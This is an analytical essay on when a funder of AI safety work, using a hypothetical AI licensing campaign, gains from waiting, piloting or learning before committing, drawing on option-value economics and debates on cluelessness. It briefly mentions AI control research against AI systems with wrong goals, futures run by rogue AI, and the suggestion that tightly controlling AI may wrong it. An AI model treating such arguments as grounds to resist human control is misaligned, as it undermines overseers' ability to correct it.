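Wiblin notes that equally well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over AI anywhere from 0.1% to 50%. These people could agree about what a law would do and still disagree about whether it would do good. Suppose a licensing law cut the chance of losing control by a tenth but made a disastrous seizure of power by a small group one percentage point more likely. Someone who puts the chance of losing control at 50% should support the law, because they would expect it to remove five percentage points of risk and add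 one. Someone who puts it at 0.1% should oppose the law, because they would expect it to remove only a hundredth of a point and add one.

Whether some of the proposed harms count as harms depends on what is good. Schmied suggests that a takeover by humans might be worse than one by AI, and that AI systems might matter morally, so tightly controlling them could wrong them. A funder could know exactly how a licensing law would work and still be unsure about these questions.

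### Varying the chance of harm

To see when a long list of possible harms strengthens the case for starting small and learning first, we can change the chance of harm in the licensing example and keep everything else the same. The campaign still does 100 units of good or 80 units of harm, and delay still shrinks both by a fifth. If p is the chance of harm, launching now is worth 100(1 − p) − 80p. Waiting, and launching only if the news is good, is worth 80(1 − p).

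| Chance of harm | Launch now | Wait and learn | Gain from learning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64 | 64 | 0 |
| 40% | 28 | 48 | 20 |
| 5/9 (about 56%) | 0 | 35.6 | 35.6 |
| 70% | −26 | 24 | 24 |
| 90% | −62 | 8 | 8 |

The last column shows the Dixit-Pindyck value, which is the gain over the better of launching now and never launching. It is zero at a 20% chance of harm, then rises to about 36 and falls to 8 as harm becomes more likely.

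Below a 5/9 chance of harm, a funder who had to choose today would launch. Learning first avoids the harm, which raises the expected value by 80p, but delays any good the campaign does, which reduces it by 20(1 − p). The gain from learning first is therefore 100p − 20, so each extra percentage point in the chance of harm adds one unit. The gain is zero at a 20% chance of harm, and below that the funder should launch at once.

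When p is above 5/9, a funder who had to choose today would stay out, so only good news can change the decision. The gain from waiting is then 80(1 − p), which shrinks as p rises because good news becomes less likely.

The gain is greatest at the break-even point, where launching now and never launching are equally good. A funder who is nearly certain of the answer either way has little to learn. If the study costs the equivalent of 10 units, it is worth paying for only when the chance of harm is between 30% and 87.5%.

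The chance of harm at which the funder breaks even depends on how large the harm would be. If a bad licensing law would do 400 units of harm instead of 80, the funder would break even at a 20% chance of harm. Learning first would gain 64 units at that chance, but only 48 at 40%. Raising the chance from 20% to 40% therefore weakens the case for learning first when the possible harm is 400, although it strengthens the case when the possible harm is 80.

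When harm is nearly certain, the funder should drop the project rather than do a small version of it. At a 90% chance of harm, a campaign a tenth of the size would be worth −6.2 if its effects were proportional to its size and nobody learned anything from it. That is better than the full campaign's −62 but worse than doing nothing. The small campaign could be worthwhile only if it taught the funder enough to make up for its likely harm.

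Karnofsky's 51/49 odds favour learning first only if the funder can find out which way the campaign will turn out. Suppose the good and the harm would both be 100 units. At 51/49, launching now would be worth 2, while waiting and learning the outcome would be worth 40.8, a gain of 38.8. At Wiblin's 60/40, the gain would be 28. But Karnofsky expects the odds to stay close to even as people learn more, and a study that left them at 51/49 wouldn't change the funder's decision.

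#### If the funder can undo part of the harm

Suppose the funder can instead launch now, find out whether the campaign is doing harm and, if it is, reverse a share r of that harm. At a 40% chance of harm, launching is then worth 60 − 32(1 − r), or 28 + 32r. Waiting is still worth 48, so launching is better only if r is more than 0.625. Reversing half the harm raises the value of launching from 28 to 44, which is still less than 48.

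The more likely harm is, the more of it the exit has to undo for launching to be better than waiting. At a 20% chance of harm, an exit that undoes any of the harm is enough. At the break-even point of 5/9, it has to undo more than 80% of the harm, and at 90% it has to undo more than 97%. These figures understate how much the exit must undo, because they assume that using the exit causes no losses and that having it doesn't weaken a campaign that is going well.

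An exit can also make a bad project look acceptable when waiting would be better. At a 60% chance of harm, launching the campaign is worth −8 without an exit and 16 with an exit that recovers half the harm. Waiting and learning is worth 32. A funder who compared launching with an exit only to doing nothing would approve the campaign, although waiting has twice the expected value.

### A likely harm and a wide spread of outcomes

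People who say that AI safety work is risky may mean that it is quite likely to do harm, or that its possible effects differ widely. Either can be true without the other. Each campaign in this table has two possible outcomes, and delay again shrinks both by a fifth.

| Campaign | Launch now | Wait and learn | Gain from learning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of 100 good, 40% chance of 80 harm | 28 | 48 | 20 |
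| 60% chance of 180 good, 40% chance of 200 harm | 28 | 86.4 | 58.4 |
| 95% chance of 100 good, 5% chance of 1,000 harm | 45 | 76 | 31 |
| 50% chance of 10 good, 50% chance of 1,000 good | 505 | 404 | 0 |

The first two campaigns have the same chance of harm and are worth the same today, but the funder gains almost three times as much from learning about the second before launching it. The funder also gains more from learning about the third than about the first, even though the third has only a 5% chance of harm, because that harm would be so large. The fourth has the widest spread of good results and no chance of harm, so the funder should launch it immediately.

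A 2023 report by Rethink Priorities, a research organization that compares ways of doing good, also separates the two. It models projects that cost $100 million and might reduce the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction. One project has a 90% chance of having an effect, and any effect has a 90% chance of being good. Another has a 20% chance of having an effect, and any effect has a 55% chance of being good, but it reduces the risk by about ten times as much when it succeeds. Both have a 9% chance of making things worse, and on average they save similar amounts of healthy life, 844 and 806 years per $1,000.

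For someone with even a slight extra aversion to making no difference or making things worse, the second project is worse than doing nothing. The first is still better than doing nothing if that aversion is small to moderate. The probabilities are assumptions that Rethink Priorities chose for its model, so they aren't evidence of how often safety projects do harm. A "45% chance of harm" can mean 45% of the cases in which a project has any effect, which for the second project is only 9% of all cases.

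This aversion is also a separate reason for caution from option value, because someone who has it would turn down the second project even if they could never learn more about it.

When possible outcomes vary widely enough, even their average is hard to estimate. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model* simulates the effects of charitable projects. When it allows for a long future, the estimated value of work on existential risk swings between positive and negative from one run to the next, even with 150,000 simulations per run. The results settle only after billions of simulations. In the model, AI projects have a real chance of raising the risk, but the swings come largely from a few outcomes in which a project saves or destroys an enormous future. The average in such a model can be clearly positive even though a funder might not be able to tell from the results of thousands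 of real projects.

### Small projects and doing nothing

If AI work in general has nearly even odds of doing harm, so do small projects. Karnofsky says someone could do great safety work and still do net harm by annoying the wrong person at the wrong time. The six-month study could also do harm. A company might use the study's list of loopholes to get around a future law, or opponents of a good law might quote the study's doubts to defeat it. A general chance of harm therefore doesn't favour the study over the campaign.

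The study still has the advantage if it can do less damage than the campaign and the funder learns something from it. Suppose the study has a 51% chance of directly doing 5 units of good and a 49% chance of doing 5 units of harm. Its direct effect would average 0.1 units of good, which is small compared with the 20 units the funder gains from learning first when the campaign has a 40% chance of harm. Even if the study were certain to do 5 units of harm, it would be worth doing. But if it might reveal a dangerous detail and do as much damage as the campaign, the funder would have to weigh that like any other large risk.

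Another argument for small projects doesn't depend on reversing any of them. Wiblin found it hard to believe that doubling all AI safety work would be only 51% likely to help. Karnofsky agreed that the odds would probably be better than that, because the good and bad luck of different projects partly cancels out. If 101 projects of equal size each had a 60% chance of helping, independently of one another, there would be about a 98% chance that more of them helped than harmed. At 51% each, the same chance would require about 10,000 projects.

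In practice, safety projects aren't independent, because grants based on the same view of the world could fail together. If a funder backs fifty small projects that all assume licensing is a good idea, that is closer to one large bet than to fifty small ones. The Long-Term Future Fund's grantmaker also compared grants to slightly favourable coin flips, but warned that one terrible grant could wipe out the good done by all the others.

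Doing nothing can also turn out to be the wrong choice. In the licensing example, it has a value of zero because it is the baseline for measuring good and harm. This doesn't mean that a world without the campaign is safe. If the campaign has a 51% chance of doing good, a funder who turns it down has a 51% chance of having made the worse choice. The funder will also spend the money eventually, perhaps on another AI project with similar odds.

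Karnofsky doubts that people can avoid the problem by leaving a decision open for the government. Nobody knows who will be in power when the option might be used, or what they will want, so giving them the option can itself do harm. For example, a funder who supports a modest law that lets officials introduce licensing later is relying on whoever is in office then to use that power well.

Odds this general are little help to the funder in choosing a project. Karnofsky thinks that even giving out bed nets to prevent malaria has close to a 50/50 chance of doing more harm than good, judged by its effects on all future generations. Nobody takes this as a reason to hand out fewer nets at a time. To choose between the campaign and the study, the funder needs evidence about how each might go wrong and how much damage that would do.

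## Must one act in order to learn?

Some of that evidence may come only from campaigning. A researcher can work out which AI models a licence would cover, but not how voters would react to a campaign that nobody has run. The licensing example has so far assumed independent learning, in which the evidence arrives whether or not anyone acts. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, contrasted this with dependent learning, which requires undertaking at least part of the project.

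### Oil wells and wild plants

In Arrow and Fisher's 1974 model, information about the value of a wilderness arrives with time, whatever the government builds. Freeman (1984), in *The quasi-option value of irreversible development*, considered the case where only development reveals its consequences. The prospect of learning is then a reason to develop some of the land, because a government that leaves all of it alone will know no more next year than it does now. Miller and Lad (1984), in *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions*, made the same point independently. Fisher and Hanemann accepted the point and thought it hardly needed algebra to show it.

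The licensing example shows the effect if the chance of harm is 60%. Launching the whole campaign is then worth −8, so a funder who expected to learn nothing would not launch it. Suppose that launching a quarter of the campaign would reveal whether the whole helps or harms, and that nothing else would. The quarter loses 2 units on average, but there is a 40% chance of learning that the campaign helps. The other three quarters would then do 60 units of good, even after the delay. The plan is worth 0.4 × 60 − 2 = 22, so the funder should start the campaign even though it looks harmful on present evidence.

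At the original 40% chance of harm, a funder who expected to learn nothing would launch everything, which is worth 28. Launching a quarter and then deciding about the rest is worth 7 + 36 = 43. Here the prospect of dependent learning makes the funder launch less, but still launch some.

Freeman had also argued that quasi-option value can be negative even when learning does not depend on whether one acts. Fisher and Hanemann replied that Freeman had confused quasi-option value with the net benefit of waiting, which can be negative.

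They defended Arrow and Fisher mainly by arguing that dependent learning is less common in land use than Freeman's case might suggest. An oil company has to drill exploratory wells, which is already a form of development, to learn whether the rock off California holds enough oil to be worth extracting. But with wild land, people are usually unsure what would be lost by destroying it. Biologists can study whether a forest's plants have medical uses without felling the forest. Even if a plan to develop the land prompts the research, the information comes from the research rather than the development.

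Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, add the example of a perennial relative of corn that grows in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Botanists found the plant by searching for it, and developing the land could have wiped it out. In a partly hypothetical calculation, Fisher and Hanemann put the option value of preserving such a place at $328 million, even though they assumed that the expected future benefits of development were about four times those of preservation.

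Holding back can even make learning possible. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, agrees that the oil example undermines the usual result, but thinks that in many circumstances people learn more the more they conserve, which strengthens the result. The same could be true of licensing. If a few states require licences and the others don't, researchers can compare them, but they couldn't make that comparison under a national law.

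A funder can study how to design a licensing law before acting, but it may have to act to learn how voters and companies will react. People often don't know how they will react until someone asks them for money or votes.

### How much action does learning take?

If learning is dependent, the funder next needs to know how large the first step has to be. Freeman assumed that a government learns everything if it develops anything at all, and nothing otherwise. Suppose instead that the funder has to launch a share m of the licensing campaign to learn whether it helps or harms. At a 40% chance of harm, the plan is worth 28m + 48(1 − m), or 48 − 20m.

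If a hundredth of the campaign is enough to learn the answer, the plan is worth 47.8, almost as much as waiting for free information. If it takes three quarters, the plan is worth 33. If it takes the full campaign, the plan is worth 28, because the funder learns the answer after there is nothing left to decide. Dependent learning is therefore a strong reason to start with a small step, though not a reason to launch in full.

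A larger step usually yields more information than a smaller one, but each addition yields less than the one before. Fisher and Hanemann concluded that the right amount of development depends on how quickly these returns diminish, and may lie between a token amount and everything. The journal version of their paper, *Quasi-Option Value* (1987), calls the result that quasi-option value is positive "surprisingly robust" to different assumptions about learning.

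Ekström, Kitapbayev and colleagues (2024), in *An Irreversible Investment Problem with a Learning-by-Doing Feature*, work out what to do when a larger commitment speeds up learning. Their investor puts money into a project that is either good or bad and can't take it out. Noisy evidence about the project arrives continuously and becomes clearer as the investor puts in more. For example, someone with a large stake in a start-up may get to attend its board meetings.

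Under some conditions on how the evidence improves, the investor should build up the stake gradually. After each addition they stop and watch, and they add more only when their estimate of the probability that the project is good reaches a threshold, which rises with the amount already invested. After bad news they stop investing, but they can't recover what they have already spent.

### Learning by doing and by waiting

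Many projects involve both kinds of learning. Pindyck's *Investments of Uncertain Cost* separates uncertainty that a firm can resolve only by building, such as how much work a project will take, from uncertainty about outside events, such as the price of materials. The two affect investment very differently. A firm may have a reason to start building to find out how hard the work is, but it can follow the price of steel without building anything.

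Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models how to regulate a new technology when a firm learns both by scaling up and by letting time pass. The firm chooses how widely to deploy the technology in each period and can never reduce it afterwards. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and a larger scale increases the gain or loss. Scaling up risks spreading something harmful, while waiting delays any benefits. The firm tends to scale up too fast, because it doesn't bear all the harm or because it collects an outsized share of the gains.

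Neither way of learning can always replace the other. A small trial that runs for ten years and a large one that runs for a month produce different information, and in this model neither is necessarily more informative. Together, they may still miss something that a large, long trial would reveal, such as a side effect that becomes visible only after enough time. Later evidence can also change how people should interpret earlier results from a small trial.

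Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, which is a cap on the technology's scale in each period. The caps never decrease over time. The firm pays nothing to operate at or below the current cap, and it cannot pay to exceed it. The regulator sets each cap using what it has learned so far from the passage of time and from deployment. The right caps are the levels the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology directly and had only its own information.

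Their first theorem is about firms that know more than the regulator, who can't tell what a firm will discover privately or exactly how far its interests differ from society's. According to the theorem, the speed limit gives society the best worst-case result across every way the firm might learn and all the preferences the model allows.

The proof's main idea concerns a firm that stays below the cap because it couldn't scale back if bad news arrived later. If the firm thinks caution is worthwhile even though it underweights the harm, caution is worth at least as much to society. The regulator therefore loses nothing by leaving the firm free below the cap, and needs only to enforce the cap.

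The second theorem concerns whether the regulator would keep to the policy. A regulator might announce one rule and later prefer another, and a firm that expects this could change its behaviour to influence the new rule. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that has the best worst-case guarantee and that the regulator would never have reason to replace, whatever had happened since it was adopted. It therefore works even if the regulator can't bind itself in advance. The theorems don't determine how high the caps should be for any real technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave that to democratic debate, along with who should set and enforce the caps.

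### Pilot early, commit late

A company deciding whether to adopt AI can deploy it fully, run a pilot or wait. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, compares the three over two periods. Tewari works at a firm that invests in AI companies, and the paper is purely theoretical. Let M be the quality of AI in the second period, which nobody knows yet. Let k be the company's skill at using AI, I the cost of full deployment and δ the discount on later gains. A pilot costs p and raises the company's skill by ℓ. Leaving out a factor for the size of the business, the two cautious plans have these values:

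- **Waiting** = δ × E[max(kM − I, 0)]
- **Piloting** = −p + δ × E[max((k + ℓ)M − I, 0)]

The "max" is there because a company that has waited or run a pilot can still decline to deploy. If the possible values of M spread further apart while their average stays the same, waiting and piloting both become more valuable, or at least no less valuable, because the company can benefit from the better outcomes and avoid the worse ones by not deploying. A company that deploys fully now can't decline later, so the value of that option depends only on the average of M and doesn't change with the spread.

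Uncertainty therefore doesn't settle whether to run a pilot or wait. A pilot is better only if it raises the expected value of the later decision by more than it costs. In one of Tewari's illustrations, AI is on average 80% better in the second period, and a system installed today would capture only a fifth of the improvement. The pilot is worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and full deployment −0.098. If the installed system could capture four fifths, full deployment would be the best choice, worth 0.358.

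Koh and Sanguanmoo, and Tewari, all write about deploying technology, so applying their results to safety projects is an analogy. The speed limit fits best where a foundation's staff know more about a campaign than its board does and are more enthusiastic about it. The board could cap spending for each half-year and raise the cap as results come in. But neither model includes an opponent who reacts to the first step, and a political campaign can usually expect one.

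Tewari's pilot also differs from the funder's because it makes the company better at using AI by a known amount, rather than producing uncertain evidence about whether AI would help or harm the company. A pilot campaign that trained organizers for a later national one would fit this model, but a pilot meant to test whether an intervention helps or harms needs a separate calculation.

### A pilot of the licensing campaign

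Suppose a pilot in one state costs 5 units and is the only source of information about whether the national campaign would help or harm. The chance of harm is still 40%. The pilot gives the right answer with probability a, whether the campaign would help or harm, and the funder launches the full campaign only after a favourable result. Because of the delay, launching then does 80 units of good or 64 of harm, so the plan is worth 0.6 × 80a − 0.4 × 64(1 − a) − 5.

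| Accuracy of the pilot | Value of the plan | Difference from launching at once (28) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20.9 | −7.1 |
| 80% | 28.3 | +0.3 |
| 90% | 35.6 | +7.6 |
| 100% | 43.0 | +15.0 |

The pilot must be about 80% accurate to match an immediate launch, because it has to make up for its own cost of 5 and the 5.6 that the funder loses by delaying. At 70% accuracy, the result would improve the later decision by only 3.5, so even a funder who couldn't launch for six months anyway shouldn't pay for the pilot. Below about 65%, the result is worthless, because the funder should launch the campaign even if the result is unfavourable.

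A second pilot wouldn't help much. If the funder ran two independent pilots at the same time, each 70% accurate and costing 5, the best plan would be to launch unless both results were bad. That plan is worth 20.6, slightly less than the plan with one pilot. The second result would add even less if the pilots shared a flaw, such as both being run in states that already favour regulation.

The same weak pilot can be worthwhile for a project that looks worse. At a 60% chance of harm, a pilot with 70% accuracy makes the plan worth 5.9, compared with zero for staying out. The funder wouldn't have launched the campaign without the pilot, so delaying the launch to run it loses nothing.

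Higher stakes also favour the pilot, in line with Tewari's result. The earlier campaign that could do 180 units of good or 200 of harm is also worth 28 if launched immediately, but 51.3 if launched only after an 80% accurate pilot supports it.

The pilot's two possible mistakes lead to different losses. At 80% accuracy, it wrongly stops a good campaign 12% of the time, for an average loss of 9.6, and lets a bad one through 8% of the time, for an average loss of 5.1. A funder who thinks only about preventing harm could design a pilot that rejects the campaign too readily.

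### When does a small project tell us about a large one?

A pilot's accuracy depends largely on whether the small version would go wrong in the same way as the large one. Suppose the pilot never flags a good campaign as harmful, but can detect only harms that appear in a single state. If it would detect half of all harmful campaigns, the plan is worth 48 − 12.8 − 5 = 30.2. If it would detect only a third, the plan is worth 25.9, less than launching at once. The pilot must detect about 41% of harmful campaigns for the plan to match launching at once. Even if it detects half, a favourable result still leaves a 25% chance that the national campaign would do harm.

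#### Effects that appear only at scale

A licensing law in one state might do little to concentrate the AI industry, because companies could keep operating elsewhere. A national law that only the largest companies could afford to comply with might drive out smaller ones. The Cato Institute's worry that companies would capture the regulator is also hard to test in a small state, since companies have little reason to capture a regulator with little power.

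A small trial can also make a good policy look bad. Companies might respond to one state's licensing law by moving their data centres across the border, but a national law would be harder to escape. A funder who saw them leave might conclude that licensing doesn't work, when the trial has shown only that it doesn't work if a single state adopts it alone.

#### Opponents who react only to large campaigns

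An AI company might ignore a campaign in one small state but spend heavily to defeat a national one. Political parties might take no position on licensing until it became a national issue. A quiet pilot would then show how people respond to the arguments for licensing when hardly anyone is arguing against it. This matters a great deal to the funder if the main danger is the kind of polarization Karnofsky described.

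Opponents could instead concentrate on the pilot because they expect other states to copy it. The pilot would then face more resistance per voter than the national campaign, and its failure would be weaker evidence about the national campaign's chances.

The funder could run the pilot in a large state where AI companies have a lot to lose, so that opponents are likely to take the campaign seriously. That would make the pilot more informative, but also more expensive and harder to undo. A backlash there could spread to other states before the funder had decided whether to go national. Making a pilot more like the full campaign generally makes its results more reliable, but it also increases the harm a mistake can do.

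#### Harms that surface years later

A larger pilot doesn't help if the harm takes time to appear. A licensing office could work well for its first few years, while its staff are new and the public is watching, and later come under the influence of the industry it licenses. A successful six-month pilot is weak evidence against this kind of harm.

Suppose a harmful campaign has only a 10% chance of showing its harm in any given half-year. After six months without trouble, the chance that the campaign is harmful falls from 40% to 37.5%. After two years without trouble, it is still about 30%. The funder learns little from each half-year and becomes only slightly more confident.

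*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) shows how this can go badly wrong when harms are rare and extreme. A developer grows steadily more optimistic as long as no disaster occurs. It may be just optimistic enough to continue at every stage, even though society, given the same evidence, would prefer it to stop. Under a simple tax on development, society's worst-case losses have no limit.

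They recommend a hard quota, with no additional tax on development below it. This resembles a regulatory sandbox, which lets companies test new products within limits under a regulator's supervision. By 2020, regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions had set up some form of sandbox for financial technology, and the European Union's AI Act requires member states to set them up for AI. A regulator can move the quota only in response to its own evidence, not just because the developer has become more confident.

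This is also a reason to be cautious about the judgement in their 2026 paper that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments now looks premature. They give two reasons, that more powerful systems haven't caused significant harm and that scaling them up has taught people a great deal. The second is a good example of learning by doing. The first is weaker evidence if the harms that worried the signatories are rare and extreme, because a few years without a disaster would then be likely whether or not their worries were justified.

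A longer pilot gives late harms more time to appear, but it also delays any good the campaign does. Suppose each further six months reduces the campaign's effects by another fifth. With a perfectly accurate pilot, the plan is worth 33.4 if the pilot takes a year and 25.7 if it takes eighteen months. The funder would do better to launch at once than to run the eighteen-month pilot.

### What different projects can reveal

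Besides a desk study or a state campaign, the funder could pay for a prototype, such as a mock licence review in which former regulators assess one model with help from a company that volunteers. It could also support a policy trial in which one state requires licences.

| Project | What it could reveal | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Research, such as the six-month study | Which models a law would cover, obvious loopholes, how similar laws have worked | How voters, companies and officials would behave |
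| Prototype, such as a mock licence review | How long a review takes, what information reviewers lack, which tests are too vague to apply | What companies would do if a refusal cost them money |
| State campaign | Which arguments persuade voters, who joins the coalition, early signs of a backlash | Whether licences make AI safer, how opponents would fight a national campaign |
| Policy trial in one state | The cost of complying, attempts to evade the law, legal challenges | Effects on the whole industry, capture that takes years |
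| Full national campaign | How national parties, companies and voters react and, if it succeeds, how the law works | What would have happened without it |

Research and prototypes come closest to independent learning, because the funder can do them without trying to change any law. State campaigns and policy trials test people's reactions but also cause some of those reactions. None of these projects can reliably reveal a danger that nobody has thought to look for.

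Starting with the research would usually make sense. If the study finds that companies could easily avoid any workable licence, the funder doesn't need to spend money finding out whether voters like the idea. If the study finds no such problem, the funder can decide whether a state campaign could settle the remaining doubts.

Sometimes only the full-scale project would be informative. Carpenter recounted how American drug regulators learned to judge medicines by running a national approval system for decades, and a small trial could hardly have given them the same experience. If the funder's main doubts about licensing are of this kind, a pilot would add cost and delay, and the funder would learn little from it. The funder would have to decide whether to launch using the evidence it already has, and if it launched, much would depend on whether the law included a workable way to end licensing.

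## Can the sign of the effect be learned in time, and by whom?

A way to end licensing gives people a chance to change course later, as does a pilot or a delay. That chance is valuable only if decisive information arrives before the last opportunity to act, and if whoever can act by then uses the chance well. The licensing example has mostly assumed both conditions.

Suppose instead that the funder must decide within six months, and that there is a chance q that it will know by then whether the campaign helps or harms. If it still doesn't know, it will launch on present evidence, and that delayed launch is worth 22.4. At the original 40% chance of harm, waiting is worth 22.4 + 25.6q and launching today is worth 28, so the funder should wait only if q is above about 22%.

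Six months of research could easily meet that threshold if the funder mainly wants to know whether companies could evade a licence, but it is much less likely to if the funder cares about all of the law's effects on everyone who will ever live.

### Effects that nobody has thought of

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, argues that people with such a broad goal can't justify preferring any act to any other. The argument is about impartial altruists, who care equally about everyone affected, wherever and whenever they live. It has three premises:

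1. To justify preferring one act to another, impartial altruists need a reason to expect that an ideal version of themselves, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give it the higher expected value. A rule of thumb in its favour isn't enough.
2. If their understanding of the consequences is too coarse, they have no such reason. Any exact figure would be arbitrary, and so would a best guess about which act is better.
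3. Their understanding is in fact that coarse, largely because of unawareness, which means not having thought of, or not being able to conceive, some of the outcomes that matter.

If the premises are true, impartial altruists are clueless, meaning they have no non-arbitrary way to judge whether an act's total long-run effects are good or bad. DiGiovanni supports the third premise partly by citing past discoveries that reversed people's view of a project. Dai's argument that solving well-understood safety problems could hasten the release of dangerous systems may be an example. A funder who had never heard it might have been confident that such work was good, and nobody can show that no more arguments like it remain to be found.

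DiGiovanni argues that not knowing whether the unknown good effects or the unknown bad effects are larger is no reason to think they cancel out exactly. Someone who learns of a new way for licensing to backfire should probably also revise their view of the effects still undiscovered, and it would be a coincidence if the good and bad ones stayed balanced after that revision.

### Two kinds of robustness

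A project can fail to do good because it tries to change the wrong thing or because it doesn't have the intended effect. DiGiovanni's *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness* uses Anni Leskelä's framework to separate these problems. A project has outcome robustness if changing its target in the intended direction would do good overall. It has implementation robustness if it would change the target in that direction without side effects that outweigh the benefit. The argument for either kind of robustness must not depend on factors that are unusually hard to estimate.

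If the target is the number of options left open, outcome robustness depends on whether more options would lead to better futures, which they won't if the people who inherit them choose badly. Implementation robustness depends on whether the project preserves options. A funder might support the White House's voluntary scheme as a stopgap that commits nobody to anything, but Congress might then decide that the scheme makes a licensing law unnecessary. Canceling the scheme would be easy, but it might not bring back the chance to pass a law.

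DiGiovanni's *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* uses a numerical model to show how changing one estimate can reverse the verdict on AI control research, which tries to stop AI systems from doing harm even if they have the wrong goals. In the model, the value of a whole future ranges from −0.5 to 2.

In one case, the research lowers the probability of a future run by rogue AI by two percentage points and raises the probability of a future run by relatively benevolent humans by one point. Most of the remaining point goes to other futures. If the rogue future is worth 0.7, the research is worth +0.0058 when the benevolent future is worth 2.0, but −0.0122 when the benevolent future is worth only 0.2. The research lacks outcome robustness because its sign depends on the value assigned to the benevolent future.

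In another case, the research lacks implementation robustness. It makes a rogue future 0.2 points less likely. If the benevolent future gains all of that probability, the research is worth +0.0010. If four fifths of it goes instead to other bad outcomes, perhaps including a war between great powers, the research is worth −0.0003.

DiGiovanni acknowledges that the numbers are made up, since the point is that nobody has grounds for narrower ranges. The model shows that the verdict depends heavily on estimates that are hard to check, but not that the estimates at both ends of a range deserve to be taken seriously. Rejecting the 0.2 still takes more than confidence that benevolent humans would run the future better than rogue AI. Only half of the probability taken from the rogue future goes to the benevolent one, so in the first case the research does good only if the benevolent future is worth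 more than about 1.42, roughly twice as much as the rogue one.

### Why more evidence may not settle the matter

Suppose the funder can only place the campaign's chance of harm somewhere between 30% and 80%. The value of launching is then between +46 and −44. A mildly encouraging study lowers the range to between 25% and 75%, which changes the value to between +55 and −35. The funder still can't say whether the campaign is better than nothing. Philosophers call this insensitivity to mild sweetening. For the campaign to be better than nothing across the whole range, the study would have to bring the upper end below 5/9, or about 56%.

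This follows from DiGiovanni's rule that one act is better than another only if it has higher expected value under every set of probabilities the person can't rule out.

Waiting can still be the best choice when the chance of harm is vague. If the study were certain to reveal whether the campaign helps or harms, waiting would be best at every point in the range. At a 30% chance of harm, waiting would be worth 56 and launching 46. At 80%, waiting would be worth 16 and launching −44.

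The difficulty comes when the funder also can't say how reliable the study is. Suppose its accuracy could be anywhere from 50%, no better than a coin flip, to 100%. At a 30% chance of harm and 50% accuracy, the funder would learn nothing and launch anyway after the delay, getting 36.8 instead of 46. At an 80% chance of harm and perfect accuracy, the study is clearly worth waiting for. Neither plan is better across the whole range, so by DiGiovanni's rule the funder has no reason to prefer the study. Unawareness therefore weakens the case for waiting most when it leaves people unable to judge whether their research would reveal what matters.

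DiGiovanni adds a case in which the altruist has no reason to think more, even though doing so is certain to lead to a good project. Suppose that without the study the funder would launch the campaign in six months, with an estimated value between −35 and +37. With the study, it would find a modest project worth 5 under every estimate. The modest project is better than doing nothing, but under the most hopeful estimate it is worse than the campaign. DiGiovanni calls this picture oversimplified and allows that some other principle might justify thinking more.

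#### Full cluelessness and reversible projects

If the funder is clueless about the long-run effects of everything it could do, it has no reason to prefer the campaign, the study or keeping its money in the bank. It therefore has no reason to prefer reversible options either. DiGiovanni holds that impartial altruism gives no reason to favour any option over any other, including doing nothing. Other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide people. They might rule out a misleading campaign, for example, but they don't favour a project just because someone could undo it.

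*Reversibility*, an essay on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, argues the opposite, that impartial altruists should prefer projects that are easier to steer in the long term. But as Schubert and Garfinkel pointed out, reversibility is worth nothing to someone who will never learn more, so the argument for steerable projects holds only if cluelessness is partial or temporary.

One commenter on *Cluelessness* argued that people should carry on with their plans, since cluelessness doesn't make any alternative look better. Another answered that cluelessness also removes the reasons for the original plan. Neither argument gives a funder who had planned to launch the campaign a reason to switch to something more reversible.

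### Treating unawareness as ordinary uncertainty

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill deny that unawareness is a special problem. As DiGiovanni summarizes their view, people lack information about consequences under both unawareness and ordinary uncertainty, and can still weigh up the possibilities. DiGiovanni answers that people can specify the outcomes they are weighing only under ordinary uncertainty.

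People make sensible decisions all the time without listing every outcome, and a funder could add an entry for "something we haven't thought of". But it would have to put a value on that entry. Suppose it gives the entry a 10% chance and can say only that its value lies between −500 and +500. The campaign, which was worth 28, is now worth anything from about −25 to +75. On Greaves and MacAskill's view, the funder may choose a single figure within that range, but the view doesn't determine which one.

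If the funder settles on a figure, the earlier calculations apply. They don't guarantee a premium for reversible work, because the funder must also estimate the chance of learning the sign in time. If it thinks that chance is only 10%, it should launch at once. A funder can therefore reject the argument from unawareness and still conclude that it would learn too little by waiting.

Toby Crisford's *A case for ignoring unawareness* offers a more practical defence, which is to prefer simple, robust arguments and set aside considerations nobody has thought of. This would help the case for reversibility, because "don't do what you can't undo" is a simple argument. But "pass a law before there is a disaster" is also simple, so the funder would need another way to choose between them.

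### Exploring to make feedback possible

People who do nothing will probably learn very little about their effects, while people who explore at least have a chance to. *The Learning Trap* (dan.pandori, 2026) develops this reply with simulations. Claude Fable 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote the essay and the code, and dan.pandori reproduced the results and endorsed the argument.

In the first simulation, agents chose repeatedly among ten projects, about half of them harmful, and got noisy feedback on whichever they tried. One agent had vague estimates and acted only if a project looked good under all of them. It never acted in 300 runs of 500 steps each, because without acting it couldn't get the evidence that would have narrowed its estimates. Another agent started with the same vague estimates but picked at random among the options it couldn't rule out. It did about as well as an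 agent with precise probabilities.

The second simulation removes the feedback, and a best guess then does no better than a coin flip. The essay concedes that DiGiovanni is right about decisions made without such feedback.

The third model compares staying in a familiar area, worth 1 per step, with entering an unfamiliar one. One visit reveals whether the new area is good or bad. The agent gets 2 per step if it is good, but loses 50 once and returns home if it is bad. With 10 steps left, exploring is better if the new area has at least an 84% chance of being good. With 100 steps the threshold is 34%, and with 500 it is 9%. An agent with 500 steps left should therefore explore even if it knows only that the chance is between 15% and 90%, because that whole range is above 9%.

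DiGiovanni makes two objections. Nobody knows how much time is left, and if it could be either 100 steps or 500, the agent has no clear answer. Discovering some new considerations is also much easier than discovering all those that decide the sign. An agent that explores might discover three surprising facts about licensing and still miss a fourth that outweighs them.

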